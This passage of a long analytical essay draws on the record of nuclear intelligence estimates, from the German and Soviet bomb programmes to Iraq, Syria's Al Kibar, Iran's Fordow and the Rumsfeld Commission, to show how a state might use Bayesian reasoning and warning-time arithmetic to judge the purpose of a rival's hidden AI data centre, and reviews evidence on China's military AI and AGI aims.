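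The German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the work shrank to a modest reactor project. The Allied scientists were right about most of the ingredients of a German bomb programme. But they were working so hard on their own bomb because they feared a German one, and they assumed the Germans felt the same urgency.

The Americans corrected the mistake in late 1944, when the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies across Europe, found papers in Strasbourg that revealed how little the Germans had achieved. A War on the Rocks review of Vince Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies* counts the case as a success because American intelligence ultimately judged that Germany was well behind. That seems generous, because the right answer came after Germany had dropped out of the race and the United States had spent most of what the bomb would cost.

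When the Americans captured Heisenberg, his team had not yet achieved a sustained chain reaction in a reactor. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article in the CIA's own journal, still describes him as having been "on the verge of building a bomb" at the time.

### The Soviet test of 1949

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In October 1946 they estimated that it would produce its first bomb between 1950 and 1953. According to Steury, the estimates then became more precise and less accurate. By July 1948 the analysts had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, and the Soviets tested a bomb five days later. Burr (2009) reports that the CIA's estimating office gave the mid-1953 date again on 20 September, after an American aircraft had collected radioactive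 debris from the test.

Other forecasts were worse. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* records that Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, and that President Truman thought they would never build one.

The analysts could learn little about the Soviet laboratories, so they started with uranium, which they thought they could measure. Prewar surveys showed that the Soviet Union had no rich ore, and Western governments had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts concluded that the programme was short of uranium and assumed that it would proceed at the American pace from wherever the shortage had left it.

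They had good evidence against this from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. He reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for that much calcium of that purity was extracting uranium metal from ore. The source later supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of it bound for a uranium plant near Moscow, and wartime aerial photographs confirmed what he had said about production.

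That much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts estimated that the Soviets had about 2,700 tons of uranium in stocks and reserves, which would have lasted less than four years at that rate. Either one of the figures was wrong or the Soviets were building far more capacity than they could fuel. In June 1947 the analysts noted that the calcium suggested two large reactors, but objected that the known ore could not supply them and kept their uranium estimate. The Soviets were in fact mining poorer deposits in the Urals, which were good enough.

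Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly physicists and engineers, trusted geological surveys more than reports from spies. The American timetable was also a bad guide to Soviet progress because the Soviets knew from the start that a bomb would work. They also had German specialists, as well as spies inside the American project who, Burr says, saved them a year or two. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, reports Houghton's view that the main difference from the German case was organisation, since Groves had controlled all the work against Germany and nobody had similar control over the Soviet problem.

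The CIA's July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, mentions that in the summer of 1947 the "highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. Together with the uranium figures, this seemed to confirm that the programme was slow. But a dictator who is angry about delays may well respond with more money and people, so the same report could have been a reason to expect an earlier bomb.

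Like the uranium estimate, State A's estimate of State B's ability rests on a count of scarce inputs, and partly on State A's faith in its own export controls. If a source reported that State B had ordered cooling equipment for 100 megawatts, an analyst who trusted the chip count might well decide that the source was mistaken.

### Iraq in 2002

In an October 2002 national estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear point. The United States invaded the following March and found no stockpiles.

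The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, reported in 2004 and assessed the country's ability to make weapons of mass destruction separately from Saddam Hussein's aims. It found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to restart one had declined since. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and abandoned its biological programme in the mid-1990s. But the group concluded that Saddam wanted to recover the ability to make such weapons once the United Nations lifted its sanctions, chiefly because of Iran. It found no written plan for doing so.

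The analysts had judged Saddam's eventual aims roughly correctly but were badly wrong about the weapons he had, even though ability is usually expected to be easier to judge than intent. They had little fresh evidence about Iraq's weapons and inferred much of what they believed from Saddam's conduct. Iraq had turned inspectors away and made false statements, as a state with something to hide would do. It had also deceived inspectors successfully before, so analysts could put any failure to find weapons down to better hiding.

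A state without banned weapons can have good reasons to act as if it had them. Bollfrass cites the view that Iraq was deliberately vague so that Iran would stay unsure and be deterred. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram, 2020) mentions another reason, that inspectors looking for banned weapons would also record the location and extent of Iraq's other arms, information its enemies could use.

Neither reason explains why Saddam would risk an invasion he was sure to lose. Schram suggests that Saddam may not have expected one. When Iraq turned inspectors away in 1998, the United States bombed its weapons facilities for four days and then stopped. Saddam could reasonably have expected something similar the next time. In Schram's mathematical model, a state that becomes better at limited strikes can make its rival bolder, because the rival thinks a full war is less likely. The model shows that this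 reasoning is coherent, but not that Saddam reasoned this way.

State B might also be secretive because it wants State A to suspect a frontier model that does not exist, or because it is protecting something else on the same industrial site.

### What the nuclear record leaves out

Historians can check past judgements only about programmes they know existed. American officials discovered Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona in late 1960, and the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* notes that this was more than five years after Israel had secretly committed to the project. Dimona was large, so somebody was likely to notice it eventually. A small programme that a government quietly abandoned might never come to light.

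A secret programme that nobody has discovered would count in the record as a correct judgement that nothing was going on. Between 1960 and 1966 American analysts made 105 negative judgements, and Miller counts 92 of them as right. If archives reveal secret weapons work behind five of the 92, the number of underestimates will rise from 13 to 18. The record therefore probably understates how often agencies miss programmes. The bias may be worse for programmes that need no large plants, such as the Soviet biological weapons effort, whose scale the West learned mainly from defectors.

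A nuclear test also reveals that a weapons programme has succeeded. In 1949, filters on an aircraft were enough to confirm the Soviet test. State B could finish a frontier model and use it for years without any comparable event. State A's analysts might then never learn whether they had been right, and would have no early failures to learn from.

The high scores for judging nuclear ability probably do not carry over to AI either. A bomb programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, which few countries have and which are hard to mistake for anything else. Bollfrass found in his wider count that estimates were more accurate when there were international inspections and less accurate when a programme relied heavily on imports. State B's site has no inspectors, and its chips are probably imported.

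An AI programme needs a data centre, but the world has thousands of them, nearly all with ordinary uses. Finding a secret data centre should therefore alarm analysts much less than finding a secret enrichment plant.

A country may build a secret enrichment plant for reasons other than a bomb. Argentina began building one at Pilcaniyeu in 1978 and announced it in 1983. About a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. Many scholars took the secrecy as proof that Argentina wanted a bomb. Bollfrass, drawing on later research, thinks it more likely that the project came from nationalist politics and resentment of American restrictions, and that the uranium was meant for naval engines. Analysts at the time would have found it hard to judge the plant's purpose. A former Argentine official said that when an American attaché asked to inspect a site seen in satellite images, his hosts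 camouflaged everything and staged a false visit.

### Starting odds for State B's site

State A's analysts begin with the following odds, which are illustrative:

| Explanation of the site | Starting odds |
|---|---|
| Commercial computing on chips obtained in breach of export controls | 60% |
| A limited military or intelligence job | 30% |
| An attempt to build a frontier model for strategic advantage | 10% |

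The commercial explanation comes first because ordinary businesses buy many of the smuggled chips. Armies and intelligence services have enough routine work to fill a site of this size. An attempt at a frontier model is less likely because the site is small for that and the attempt would probably fail, but a determined government might think a 30 per cent chance of success worth taking.

These odds already allow for the site's secrecy and size, so the analysts should not treat either as fresh evidence later.

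The nuclear record cannot supply these numbers. It shows how often agencies were right about whether a country wanted a bomb or how far it had got. Nobody has a similar record of undeclared data centres and what they turned out to be for. The nuclear record also gives no reason to raise or lower the 10 per cent, because Bollfrass found mostly underestimates while Montgomery and Mount found mostly overestimates. It does justify caution about all three figures, especially the 10 per cent.

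Analysts can apply that caution by trying other starting figures and seeing how much the answer changes. The clue with a likelihood ratio of ten raises a starting figure of 10 per cent to 53 per cent, but it would raise 5 per cent to 34 per cent and 20 per cent to 71 per cent. A government that would act at 60 per cent but not at 50 needs to know that its analysts' guess at the starting figure could decide whether it acts.

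## Working out what a hidden programme is for

State A should now use evidence about the site to adjust its starting odds, including the 10 per cent for an attempt at a frontier model (the strategic purpose). But nearly any evidence fits whichever explanation an analyst already has in mind. Armed guards fit both a secret frontier project and a building that holds smuggled chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

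Analysts can better test the explanations by asking how probable the evidence would be under each one. If guards are equally probable under all three, their presence should not change how likely each explanation seems, however sinister the guards look.

### The arithmetic of a clue

For each purpose, the analysts multiply the starting probability by the probability of seeing the clue if that purpose were the true one. They then rescale the three products to add up to 100 per cent.

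Suppose the analysts now learn that the owners of the undeclared site put a false roof over the cooling equipment after installing it. The starting odds already allow for the site being undeclared, but not for the roof. For illustration, the analysts judge that the owners would add the roof with probability 0.9 if the site's purpose is strategic, 0.8 if it is military and 0.5 if it is commercial. The commercial figure is lower because people who run smuggled chips also want to stay hidden but may not want to pay for a roof.

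| Purpose | Starting odds | Probability of the false roof | Product | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 48% |
| Limited military or intelligence | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 38% |
| Strategic | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 14% |

The probability that the project is strategic rises only from 10 to 14 per cent. Even if a strategic project were certain to have such a roof, it would reach 16 per cent. Concealment is weak evidence of any particular secret because people hide many kinds of things, which is also why Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors misled so many analysts.

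Leaving a data centre undeclared would be stronger evidence of a non-commercial purpose in a country that normally declares them. If State B published a register of every large site except this one, the commercial explanation would be much less plausible.

### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis divided clues into signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action that a state uses to create an impression, such as a promise that a data centre serves only hospitals. Honest and deceptive states can send the same signal equally easily. An index carries some evidence of its own, because observers believe it is tied to what the state can do or means to do. Examples include a private message that State A intercepts and a purchase too expensive to make for show.

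Official statements are mostly signals, but analysts shouldn't dismiss them. Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, argue that American agencies have discounted leaders' words too heavily. In the 2010s, for instance, many analysts dismissed Chinese calls for self-reliance in semiconductors, and sweeping industrial policies followed. They think leaders are often sincere about long-term goals and dishonest about timing, scale and means. Vladimir Putin said for years that he would not let Ukraine drift west, but days before invading he told the German chancellor that he would pull back troops. The argument is reasonable, though nearly all its examples are threats that came true. Counting leaders who repeated a threat for twenty years and never acted on it would make such statements look less reliable.

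In the invented case, State B's government would deny doing any secret AI work under all three explanations, so a denial doesn't help to choose between them. A decade of speeches about leading the world in AI might be weak evidence of State B's aims in general, but it wouldn't help much in working out what this building is for.

Indices can mislead too, and Jervis spent part of his book on how states manipulate them. In the early 1970s the CIA built an enormous ship to lift a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific floor. It spread the story that the ship belonged to the businessman Howard Hughes, who wanted to mine minerals from the seabed. The CIA was counting on observers to treat such a large, expensive ship as good evidence of its owner's business, as it normally would be. Soviet crews watched the ship at work in 1974 without realising what it was doing.

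It helps to ask how much it would cost to fake evidence of a site's purpose. State B could make its site look commercial by renting 3,000 of its 30,000 chips to ordinary customers. At $2 per chip-hour, the rentals would bring in about $50 million a year. Real customers are therefore poor evidence that the site is mainly commercial, unless State A can tell how much of the site they use.

### The building, its owners and its contracts

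Some features of a data centre depend on what it is for. A company that rents out computing needs fast connections to the outside world, and backup power so that its customers don't lose service. Developers training a model need fast connections between the chips. They can manage with slower outside connections, and with less backup power because they save copies of the model during training and can restart from the last one after a power cut. If State A found that hardly any network cable entered the site, the commercial explanation would be less likely. But an intelligence service also keeps its computers off public networks, so this finding would do little to distinguish the military explanation from the strategic one.

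Ownership is a limited guide to what a hidden programme is for. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how Beijing has encouraged its armed forces and state defence companies to work more closely with civilian firms. Where a government does this, a civilian owner doesn't rule out military use, and an owner with military connections may be running an ordinary business. There can also be many owners to check. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) counted 856 organisations with a stake in China's AI data centres, when the country had built or announced more than 250 of them.

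Military contracts can be informative because they often name a task. An army contract for translation software would be clear evidence that the programme has a limited military purpose, and it should lower the estimated odds that the purpose is strategic. An analyst who treats every military connection as worrying would wrongly raise those odds.

The next table gives illustrative probabilities for each kind of clue. The last column shows the probability that the programme is strategic after seeing only that clue, starting from 10 per cent.

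| Clue | If commercial | If military | If strategic | Strategic odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any network cable to the outside | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% |
| An owner linked to the defence ministry | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 16% |
| An army contract for translation software | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 5% |
| An official denial of secret AI work | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| A false roof over the cooling equipment | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14% |
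| Leading researchers vanish from public work | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 45% |

Only the ratios between the numbers in a row matter. If State B issued denials only a tenth of the time, whatever the programme's purpose, all three numbers in the row would be 0.1 and the probability would still be 10 per cent.

### Researchers who go quiet

Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, looked through recent American and British journals and found that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. The field's leading researchers no longer seemed to be publishing anything. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. He was right, and the clue was good because few other things would make an exciting field stop publishing all at once.

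Suppose that State A, having found the false roof, notices that several of State B's best-known AI researchers have stopped publishing, left their posts and dropped out of conferences within a few months. The analysts put the probability of this at 0.5 if the site's purpose is strategic, since a frontier project needs such people, 0.1 if it is a limited military job and 0.05 if it is commercial. Multiplying the earlier products by these figures gives 0.015 for commercial, 0.024 for military and 0.045 for strategic. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 18, 29 and 54 per cent (rounding takes the total to 101).

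The evidence about the researchers therefore raises the probability that the programme is strategic from 14 per cent to 54, whereas the evidence about the roof changed it by four points. But the 0.5 is the analysts' estimate, not a measurement. A government that knows about Flyorov might tell its researchers to keep publishing a few harmless papers, or staff the site with clever but unknown graduates. If the analysts allow for this and lower the 0.5 to 0.2, the result falls to 32 per cent. The conclusion then changes from "probably a frontier project" to "probably not", only because the analysts have changed their opinion of how careful State B is.

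Multiplying the clues also assumes they are independent, and they may not be. If a security service runs the site, the officials who ordered the roof may have told all staff to stop publishing, even for a routine military job. Suppose the probability of silence under the military explanation, given the roof, is 0.3 rather than 0.1. The probability of the strategic explanation is then 34 per cent.

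Analysts also have to allow for how many people they were watching. If State A follows 500 researchers and 2 per cent of them leave public work in an ordinary year, to join start-ups, because of illness or for a quieter life, that is about ten people a year. Five missing people are therefore weak evidence of a hidden programme unless they share a speciality or someone can place them near the site.

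### Al Kibar

Analysts of nuclear programmes have often had much better physical evidence than this and still found it hard to work out what a programme was for. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Al Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. Israel had obtained photographs of the building's interior, in which American analysts saw a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea made plutonium for its bombs. Satellite images showed that the builders had added plain outer walls and a roof, which hid the resemblance.

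The reactor did not seem to be designed for peaceful use. No power lines led away from it, and it was badly suited to research. By elimination, its obvious purpose was to make plutonium for weapons. But Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, told President George W. Bush that the agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor and only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. They had found no plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, and nobody designing a bomb.

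In intelligence work, confidence describes how well founded a judgement is, not how probable it is. An analyst can think a weapons purpose very likely and still have low confidence, because the whole case rests on ruling out alternatives. That distinction is easy to lose in conversation with a president. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he told Israel's prime minister he couldn't justify an attack unless his agencies would call it a weapons programme, and Israel attacked without him.

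The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Nobody has publicly identified a Syrian separation plant, so the case for a weapons purpose still rests mainly on ruling out other uses. State A's analysts can rule out far less, because a hall of AI chips is consistent with all three of their explanations.

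### Fordow

In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Iran had told the nuclear inspectorate about it only a few days earlier. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. President Obama called its "size and configuration" inconsistent with a peaceful programme.

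The argument about size compares how long Fordow would have taken to make reactor fuel with how long it would have taken to make bomb material. Engineers measure enrichment in units of separative work. A large power reactor needs roughly 100,000 units a year, and each of Iran's centrifuges could do about one. Fordow would have needed more than 30 years to make one year's fuel. The uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units, which Fordow could have done in less than two years, or much less if it started with uranium that Iran had already partly enriched elsewhere.

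That all but ruled out reactor fuel. Iran said it wanted a reserve plant in case somebody bombed its main one at Natanz. A state would also build a small plant under a mountain for that purpose, and it might build one to have the means to make a bomb later, without having decided to. The plant's size was not enough to distinguish these aims from a firm plan to make weapons.

Sixteen years of watching Iran's Fordow plant didn't settle what it was for. Iran enriched uranium there to 20 per cent, stopped under the 2015 nuclear agreement, and in 2022 began enriching there to 60 per cent, a level with little civil justification. In March 2025 American agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. The United States bombed the plant that June.

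The size of State B's site is weaker evidence of its purpose than the size of an enrichment plant would be. Fuel for a reactor takes about twenty times as much enrichment as material for a bomb, but 30 megawatts is a plausible size for any of the site's three possible purposes.

### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In 2005 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they judged, also with high confidence, that it had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. *The New York Times* reported that the agencies had changed their minds largely because of notes from private discussions in which Iranian officers complained bitterly about the order to stop. The notes were an index in Jervis's sense if nobody had written them for Americans to read. The agencies set up a team to investigate whether the notes were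 a deception and decided that they were genuine.

A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as design work and secret enrichment, which left out the declared enrichment plant that Iran was still expanding at Natanz. Many people who saw only the headline concluded that the danger had passed, but the agencies wrote on the same page that Iran was at a minimum keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

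A government is much more likely to order a stop to warhead design if it has given up, or is waiting, than if it is hurrying to build a bomb. It is likely to continue enrichment whether it wants reactor fuel or is keeping open the option of a bomb. Together, the order and the enrichment suggested that Iran was waiting. It could pause design without losing much time, because enrichment usually takes longer and was continuing. In a 2015 review, the nuclear inspectorate broadly agreed about the halt. It found a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, some scattered work afterwards, and no credible sign of any after 2009.

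Training an AI model is slow, while adapting a finished one to a particular military task is comparatively quick. If State A learned that State B had disbanded a unit preparing cyberattacks, it could reasonably worry less about the next few months. But as long as State B's hidden site kept training models, State A should hardly lower its estimate of the longer-term strategic threat.

### What China wants from AI

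Outsiders have published more about the aims of China's AI work than about any other rival's. The evidence is mainly about open programmes, and careful people can interpret it quite differently.

The most detailed evidence comes from the Chinese armed forces' own requests for bids. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to help pick out and translate the documents, then read a large subset by hand. The armed forces wanted systems to find American ships and submarines, make and detect deepfakes, predict social unrest from news and social media, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Many of the budgets were small, and contractors often had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems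 and think that much of the buying was experimental.

This is good evidence that the Chinese army wants AI for a wide range of specific jobs, which matches the limited military purpose in the invented case. Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records that supports the same conclusion. It opens with a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that uses DeepSeek's AI to drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

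The requests are nearly useless as evidence of whether a secret frontier project exists. Probasco and her colleagues had only public documents, which the army published largely to reach companies it hadn't worked with before. It would not advertise there for help with its most secret project. If such a project existed, the chance of seeing it in the 9,000 documents might be one in a hundred, so not finding it should barely lower anyone's estimate of the probability that it exists.

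The army's purchase requests are slightly more telling. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that military units ask for models made by commercial companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and that one army laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s. As far as the researchers know, those companies, not the government, build China's most capable models. Units would have less reason to ask for DeepSeek's models if the state had something better to give them, although a government might well keep a secret model from ordinary units.

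The larger disagreement is over whether China's leaders are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that they are. It traces the idea back to a 2017 national plan that listed general AI among its research subjects. It also cites a state-backed institute for general AI that Beijing set up in 2020 and the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which has targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In April 2025 Xi Jinping urged the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to seize the advantage in AI.

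RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes Beijing's discussion of AI as less abstract than Washington's and centred on economic and industrial uses. The Chinese government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion in value to other industries. Chan (2026), a scholar at the Brookings Institution, testified to a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices and are not trying to achieve AGI, though companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it.

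Much of Jamestown's evidence fits either reading. Inner Mongolia's "general AI" competition drew more than 120 companies, but it was for applications, and a government that cared only about economic growth might hold the same one. The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which covers any large language model. Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech to the Politburo, and describes his 2025 remarks as a tacit endorsement.

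Chan's evidence has a similar weakness. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. That gap could mean China isn't racing, but Chan attributes China's priorities partly to shortages of chips and money, and a government that badly wanted AGI would spend in much the same way if it faced those shortages.

On the public evidence, the economic reading seems to better explain where most of the effort goes, but Jamestown is persuasive that general AI is also on the agenda. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* supports that more modest claim, describing leading state-funded institutes that openly pursue AGI by putting AI to work in a real city. The two sides are also closer than their titles suggest, because Jamestown thinks Beijing treats general AI and wide economic use as parts of one strategy. If the state took scarce chips from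 several companies and gave them to one project, for example, that could help show which side is right.

The published American assessment is compatible with both. In its annual threat report to Congress in March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". The section on AI mentions China's talent, data, government funding and efforts to spread the technology, but not AGI or any secret programme. "Leader" could mean the country with the best model, or the one whose models most of the world uses.

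The 2025 report, as quoted in Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*, said that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. American agencies use "almost certainly" for a probability of at least 95 per cent. The 2026 sentence has no such phrase, and readers can't tell whether the analysts became more certain or someone just shortened the text.

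Chinese analysts have the same difficulty with American statements. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (described in the introduction to an English translation of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, 2025). An analyst in Beijing could easily have mistaken that recommendation for American policy. Rong and Hu's essay appeared in the Chinese army's newspaper two months later, and an analyst in Washington could mistake it for Chinese policy.

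### A suspicion that missing evidence cannot weaken

China is building a military complex southwest of Beijing. Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center* gives its area as 1,500 acres, ten times that of the Pentagon, and reports that military experts expect it to replace the army's existing command centre in the Western Hills.

Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has suggested that Beijing Military City may also hide an AI project. Webster (2025) raised the idea briefly in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, an article published that August, while acknowledging that there was little public evidence of a Chinese state push for AGI. He made the case at more length in a newsletter, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. The complex is big enough for a huge data centre.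 It has heavy security, signs of underground building and room to expand, and a nearby lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat.

Webster called this only a possibility, and said his preliminary look had found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He added that a government committed to a covert programme "would seek to conceal any evidence". That is true, but if concealment can explain any lack of evidence, no search could count against the idea. Team B reasoned in the same way about Soviet submarine detection.

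Suppose an analyst gives the idea a 5 per cent chance, then studies satellite images and finds nothing. If the images would have revealed a real site 60 per cent of the time, the chance should fall to 2 per cent. If they would have revealed it only 10 per cent of the time, it should fall to about 4.5 per cent. It stays at 5 per cent only if the images could never have revealed a site. The features Webster lists don't raise the chance much, because a giant command centre would also have guards and tunnels. They show mainly that the complex could hold a data centre.

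An analyst can test the hypothesis after estimating how big the programme would be. Webster has in mind the hundreds of thousands of chips that training a leading model can take. By the rule of thumb that 10,000 H100-equivalents need 10 megawatts, 300,000 would need about 300 megawatts, supplied by a transmission line or an on-site power station. They would also make up about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that Epoch's figures imply China had at the end of 2025. The analyst could look for the power supply and for a gap of that size in the count of chips. Hiding both would be much harder than hiding a building, so finding neither should make the hypothesis considerably less likely.

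## How speed and concealment change the judgement

Evidence about a site's purpose takes time to collect. State A's analysts may need months to notice that researchers have stopped publishing or that somebody has ordered extra transformers, and State B's engineers keep working in the meantime. Warning time is the interval between detecting a programme and its success. If it is shorter than the time State A needs to respond, even a correct judgement comes too late.

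### The arithmetic of warning time

Suppose, for illustration, that State A has a 3 per cent chance each month of detecting a hidden programme it has not yet found. It misses the programme in a given month with probability 0.97, so a programme that takes *T* months finishes unseen with probability

$$0.97^{T}$$

A 36-month programme finishes undetected 33 per cent of the time, and a nine-month one 76 per cent of the time, because State A has fewer months to find the shorter programme. The shorter programme is no better hidden than the longer one.

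State A also has to act on what it finds. If its response takes six months, it must detect the programme at least six months before the end, and the chance of that is

$$1 - 0.97^{T-6}$$

This gives State A a 60 per cent chance of finding the 36-month programme in time and a 9 per cent chance of finding the nine-month one. By working four times as fast, State B has cut State A's chance to about a seventh of what it was. If the programme takes six months or less, State A cannot find it in time.

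| Monthly chance of detection | Length of programme | Finishes unseen | Found at least six months before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 36 months | 33% | 60% |
| 3% | 18 months | 58% | 31% |
| 3% | 9 months | 76% | 9% |
| 1% | 36 months | 70% | 26% |
| 1% | 18 months | 83% | 11% |
| 1% | 9 months | 91% | 3% |

With a monthly chance of 1 per cent, State A would find even the three-year programme in time only about one time in four.

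Even if State A could respond instantly, it would find the nine-month programme before it ended only 24 per cent of the time. To get back to a 60 per cent chance of finding it in time with a six-month response, State A would need about a 26 per cent chance of detecting it each month, nearly nine times the original figure.

The assumption that the monthly chance of detection stays the same when the programme speeds up may be too gloomy. A hurried programme orders more equipment and hires more people each month, so it may leave the same traces in less time. Suppose the nine-month programme has a 12 per cent chance of being detected each month, four times that of the slow one. It finishes unseen 32 per cent of the time, almost the same as the slow one. But State A finds it in time only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the slow one, because discovery comes too late in the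 last six months, which are two thirds of the programme.

State A has found one site and needs to know how much time is left there. If it found the site by chance, at an unknown point in a 36-month programme, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least six months remain. For a nine-month programme the chance is 36 per cent. These figures hardly change if the monthly chance of detection is 1 per cent instead of 3, so better surveillance would tell the analysts little about how long they have, and they need to learn when the work began.

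Finding no evidence is also less reassuring when programmes are short. Suppose the analysts put the chance of a second hidden programme at 10 per cent, and then saw no sign of it for as long as it would have taken to complete. They should lower the chance to about 4 per cent if the programme would have taken 36 months, but only to about 8 per cent if it would have taken nine.

### The Rumsfeld Commission

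American analysts faced this problem in the 1990s, when they had to judge how soon a hostile state could build a missile able to reach the United States. The CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995) forecast that no country except the established nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile that could threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. The forecast left out Alaska and Hawaii, and the analysts thought the Taepo Dong 2, a North Korean missile then in development, might reach parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian islands. They expected to detect any home-grown programme many years before deployment, and called foreign assistance a "wild card" that could sometimes speed one up.

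*Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, criticised analysts for stating the main forecast with complete certainty despite large gaps in their intelligence. A review panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, was less critical. According to the broadcaster PBS, Gates said the agencies had a strong technical case that no Third World country was likely to develop and test such a missile by itself before 2010.

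Congress then set up another panel, the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, under the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Republicans who thought the agencies complacent chose six of its nine members, but the panel also included the physicist Richard Garwin, a well-known critic of missile defence. In July 1998 the commission unanimously concluded that the United States might have "little or no warning" before a hostile state deployed new missiles. It judged that North Korea or Iran could inflict major destruction on the country within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and that Washington might not know of the decision for several of those years.

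The commissioners thought the new missile states could develop missiles faster than the superpowers had, because a state that only wants to threaten a city doesn't need many missiles, or accurate or reliable ones. These states could also buy a great deal of foreign help, which the commissioners called "a fact". They were increasingly able to hide their work, too. The commissioners' best example was North Korea's No Dong missile, which had a range of 1,300 km. It had reportedly been tested only once, in 1993, and the commissioners judged that North Korea had deployed it long before the American government realised.

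The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, disagreed. In a letter quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*, their chairman, Hugh Shelton, told a senator on 24 August that they remained confident of getting the necessary warning. A week later North Korea launched a Taepo Dong 1 with a third stage that American intelligence had not known existed.

The launch showed that the commissioners were right about surprise, but Robert Walpole, the intelligence officer responsible for the missile estimates, gave the Senate a more mixed account. In *The Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, Walpole (2000) said the agencies had predicted in 1994 roughly when North Korea would show that it had a rocket of intercontinental range. They had expected flight tests to start years earlier than they did, and had predicted the wrong rocket. He concluded that it is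 easier to detect a missile programme and estimate its timing than to predict what the missile will look like or how well it will perform. State A's analysts could make the same kind of mistake. They might correctly forecast when State B will finish a model, yet prepare for a good general model when State B has built one that is mediocre overall but excellent at breaking into networks.

### "Could" and "likely"

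After the launch, the agencies changed how they wrote their estimates. Walpole explained that earlier estimates had described the developments analysts considered most likely, while the commission had looked only at what a country could do. From 1999 the agencies gave both judgements, which could differ widely. Walpole testified that Iraq "could" test an intercontinental missile between 2001 and 2005, but that most analysts thought it unlikely to test one that threatened the United States before 2015.

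The agencies also began dating a threat from a missile's first successful flight test instead of its deployment, because a state might use a single tested missile to threaten others. This change alone brought their forecasts forward by a few years.

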